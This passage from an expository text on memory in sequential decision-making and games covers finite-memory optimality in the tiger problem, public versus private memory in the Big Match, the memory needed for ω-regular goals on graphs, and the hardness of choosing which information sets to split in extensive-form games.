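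The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the corridor, the whole history reveals how close the junction is, but the bit and the present observation don't, so the second condition fails. The one-bit strategy is still optimal, because the player keeps walking whatever the distance. A player needs to tell two histories apart only if it should act differently after them, now or later.

In the tiger problem, each hint about the safe door is right 85% of the time, so the player's belief depends only on how many more hints have favoured one door than the other. This lead can be any whole number, but a player who opens the favoured door as soon as its lead reaches two needs only three memory states: left ahead by one, level, and right ahead by one. After each opening, the tiger chooses a door again at random and the count restarts from level. Opening at a lead of two averages about 1.08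 points per round, compared with 0.98 for waiting until the lead is three and −1 for the memoryless player who listens forever.

Now suppose somebody may ask the player at any time for the probability that the tiger is on the left, and the fine is the square of the error. The best answer is then different for every lead, so no finite memory is exactly optimal. A player who stops counting at a large lead still comes close to optimal.

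Sinha and Mahajan also report a bound on the loss from using a memory that meets the two conditions only approximately. Let ε be the largest error in predicting the reward, and d the largest error in the probability of any event concerning the next memory state. If the player calculates values V as if the memory were the full state, and acts on them, it loses at most

2/(1 − γ) × [ε + γd(V_max − V_min)]

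This guarantee is often loose. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and errors of 0.01, the bound can be as high as 2 out of a possible 10.

### Memory that an opponent can see

In a game, it also matters whether the opponent knows what the player remembers. In the Big Match, where the guesser can end play by guessing 1, the guesser can secure close to 1/2 by keeping an unlimited tally. This uses a number of memory states proportional to the number of rounds. Hansen and colleagues ask how far the guesser can reduce that number.

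A memory is *public* if the opponent can see its state and *private* otherwise. A memory with a deterministic update rule is always public, since an opponent who knows the rule can work out the state by watching the game.

A finite public memory doesn't help the guesser in the Big Match. Suppose first that the guesser has no clock. In each memory state, the chance of stopping is then either zero or at least some fixed p > 0. In states where it is zero, the hider picks 1 and the guesser earns nothing. In the other states, the hider picks 0. The guesser then earns a point for each round in which play continues, but in each round there is a chance of at least p that play stops on a wrong guess. If p = 1/100, the guesser expects at most 99 points in total, so the long-run average is zero. Hansen and colleagues prove that adding a clock doesn't help.

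The hider can't use this reply if the memory is private. In earlier work, the same authors found strategies with finitely many private memory states and a clock that come as close as we like to 1/2. No one yet knows whether finite private memory is enough in every stochastic game.

| Guesser's memory | Best long-run guarantee |
|---|---|
| A clock only | 0 |
| Finite and public, with or without a clock | 0 |
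| Finite and private, with a clock | As close to 1/2 as we like |
| Public, growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds | As close to 1/2 as we like |

The last row holds for the value of every stochastic game, even without a clock. Hansen and colleagues do this with random memory updates. A simplified version is a counter that can show only 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. When it shows 64 and the player wants to add 1, it jumps to 128 with probability 1/64 and otherwise stays at 64. The average increase is exactly 1, but the counter needs only 21 states to get past a million.

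In the real construction, neighbouring levels are closer, differing by a factor of 1 + ε/9, where ε is the loss the player will accept. For ε = 0.1, the player needs about 1,250 levels to cover a factor of a million. Each level corresponds to a discount factor, which the player uses as in Mertens and Neyman's strategy. In the Big Match, a clock-free strategy with deterministic updates needs a number of states proportional to the number of rounds.

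Hansen and colleagues point out that backup copies of a private memory give an attacker more places to read it, whereas a player with a good public-memory strategy loses nothing if somebody reads a copy.

### Memory for goals on graphs

Julius Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved in 1969 that in a turn-based game on a finite graph with any ω-regular goal, the winner has a finite-memory strategy. Yuri Gurevich and Leo Harrington extended this to infinite graphs in 1982.

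The *memory of a goal* is the smallest number of memory states with which Eve can win every game with that goal that she can win. For goals that never need memory, this number is 1. If Eve has to see each of n colours infinitely often, it is n. She can win with n states by remembering which colour she wants next. She needs all n at a single vertex with n loops of different colours, because a deterministic strategy uses only one loop for each memory state.

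Until recently, nobody knew whether an algorithm could find this number for every ω-regular goal. *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (Casares and Ohlmann, 2025) shows that one can, and that deciding whether k states are enough is in NP. It also proves that the number is the same for finite and infinite graphs. If two goals need k₁ and k₂ states, and one of them doesn't depend on any finite opening stretch of play, a player who has to achieve at least one of the goals needs at most k₁ × k₂ states.

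To show that a goal needs no memory, it is enough to check graphs where Eve owns every vertex. Casares and Ohlmann show that this shortcut fails for larger memories, because an opponent can force Eve to remember more than she would need to alone. Eve may also need exponentially more memory states if she can update her memory only according to the colours she sees, and not the arrows themselves.

### Spending a little recall

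In a game tree, we can give a player more memory by splitting the player's information sets. Suppose a player watches two coin tosses, forgets them, and then has to say whether they matched. All four results lead to the same information set, so the player is right half the time. One split that separates matching results from the others is enough to make the player always right, but splitting by the result of the first toss doesn't improve the player's chances.

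*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* studies how to choose the best k splits, where each split divides one information set in two and can restore only information the player once had. Choosing them is NP-hard even for a single player, and even with an oracle that instantly gives the best payoff in any game.

The proof uses a covering problem. Suppose a mechanic learns which of 12 parts has failed, forgets it on the way to the van, and can take only one toolkit. Each toolkit repairs three particular parts, so a mechanic who remembers nothing can repair the failed part one time in four. With three splits, the mechanic has four information sets and can take a different toolkit in each. The repair is certain only if four of the toolkits together cover all 12 parts without overlapping. With many parts and toolkits, deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-hard.

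Even a free split can hurt a player who accepts any equilibrium. In the earlier game, a player chooses L or R twice and earns 1 for LL, 2 for RR and nothing otherwise. If the player can't tell the two choices apart, it chooses L with the same probability p both times, and its expected payoff is p² + 2(1 − p)². The only evidential equilibrium is p = 0, which earns 2. If the player knows which choice it is making but forgets what it chose first, always choosing L is also an equilibrium, as we saw, so the player may earn only 1. This equilibrium also passes the stricter test that considers situations the player reaches only by accident. It fails that test only if the player has full recall, because a player who remembered choosing R would choose R again.
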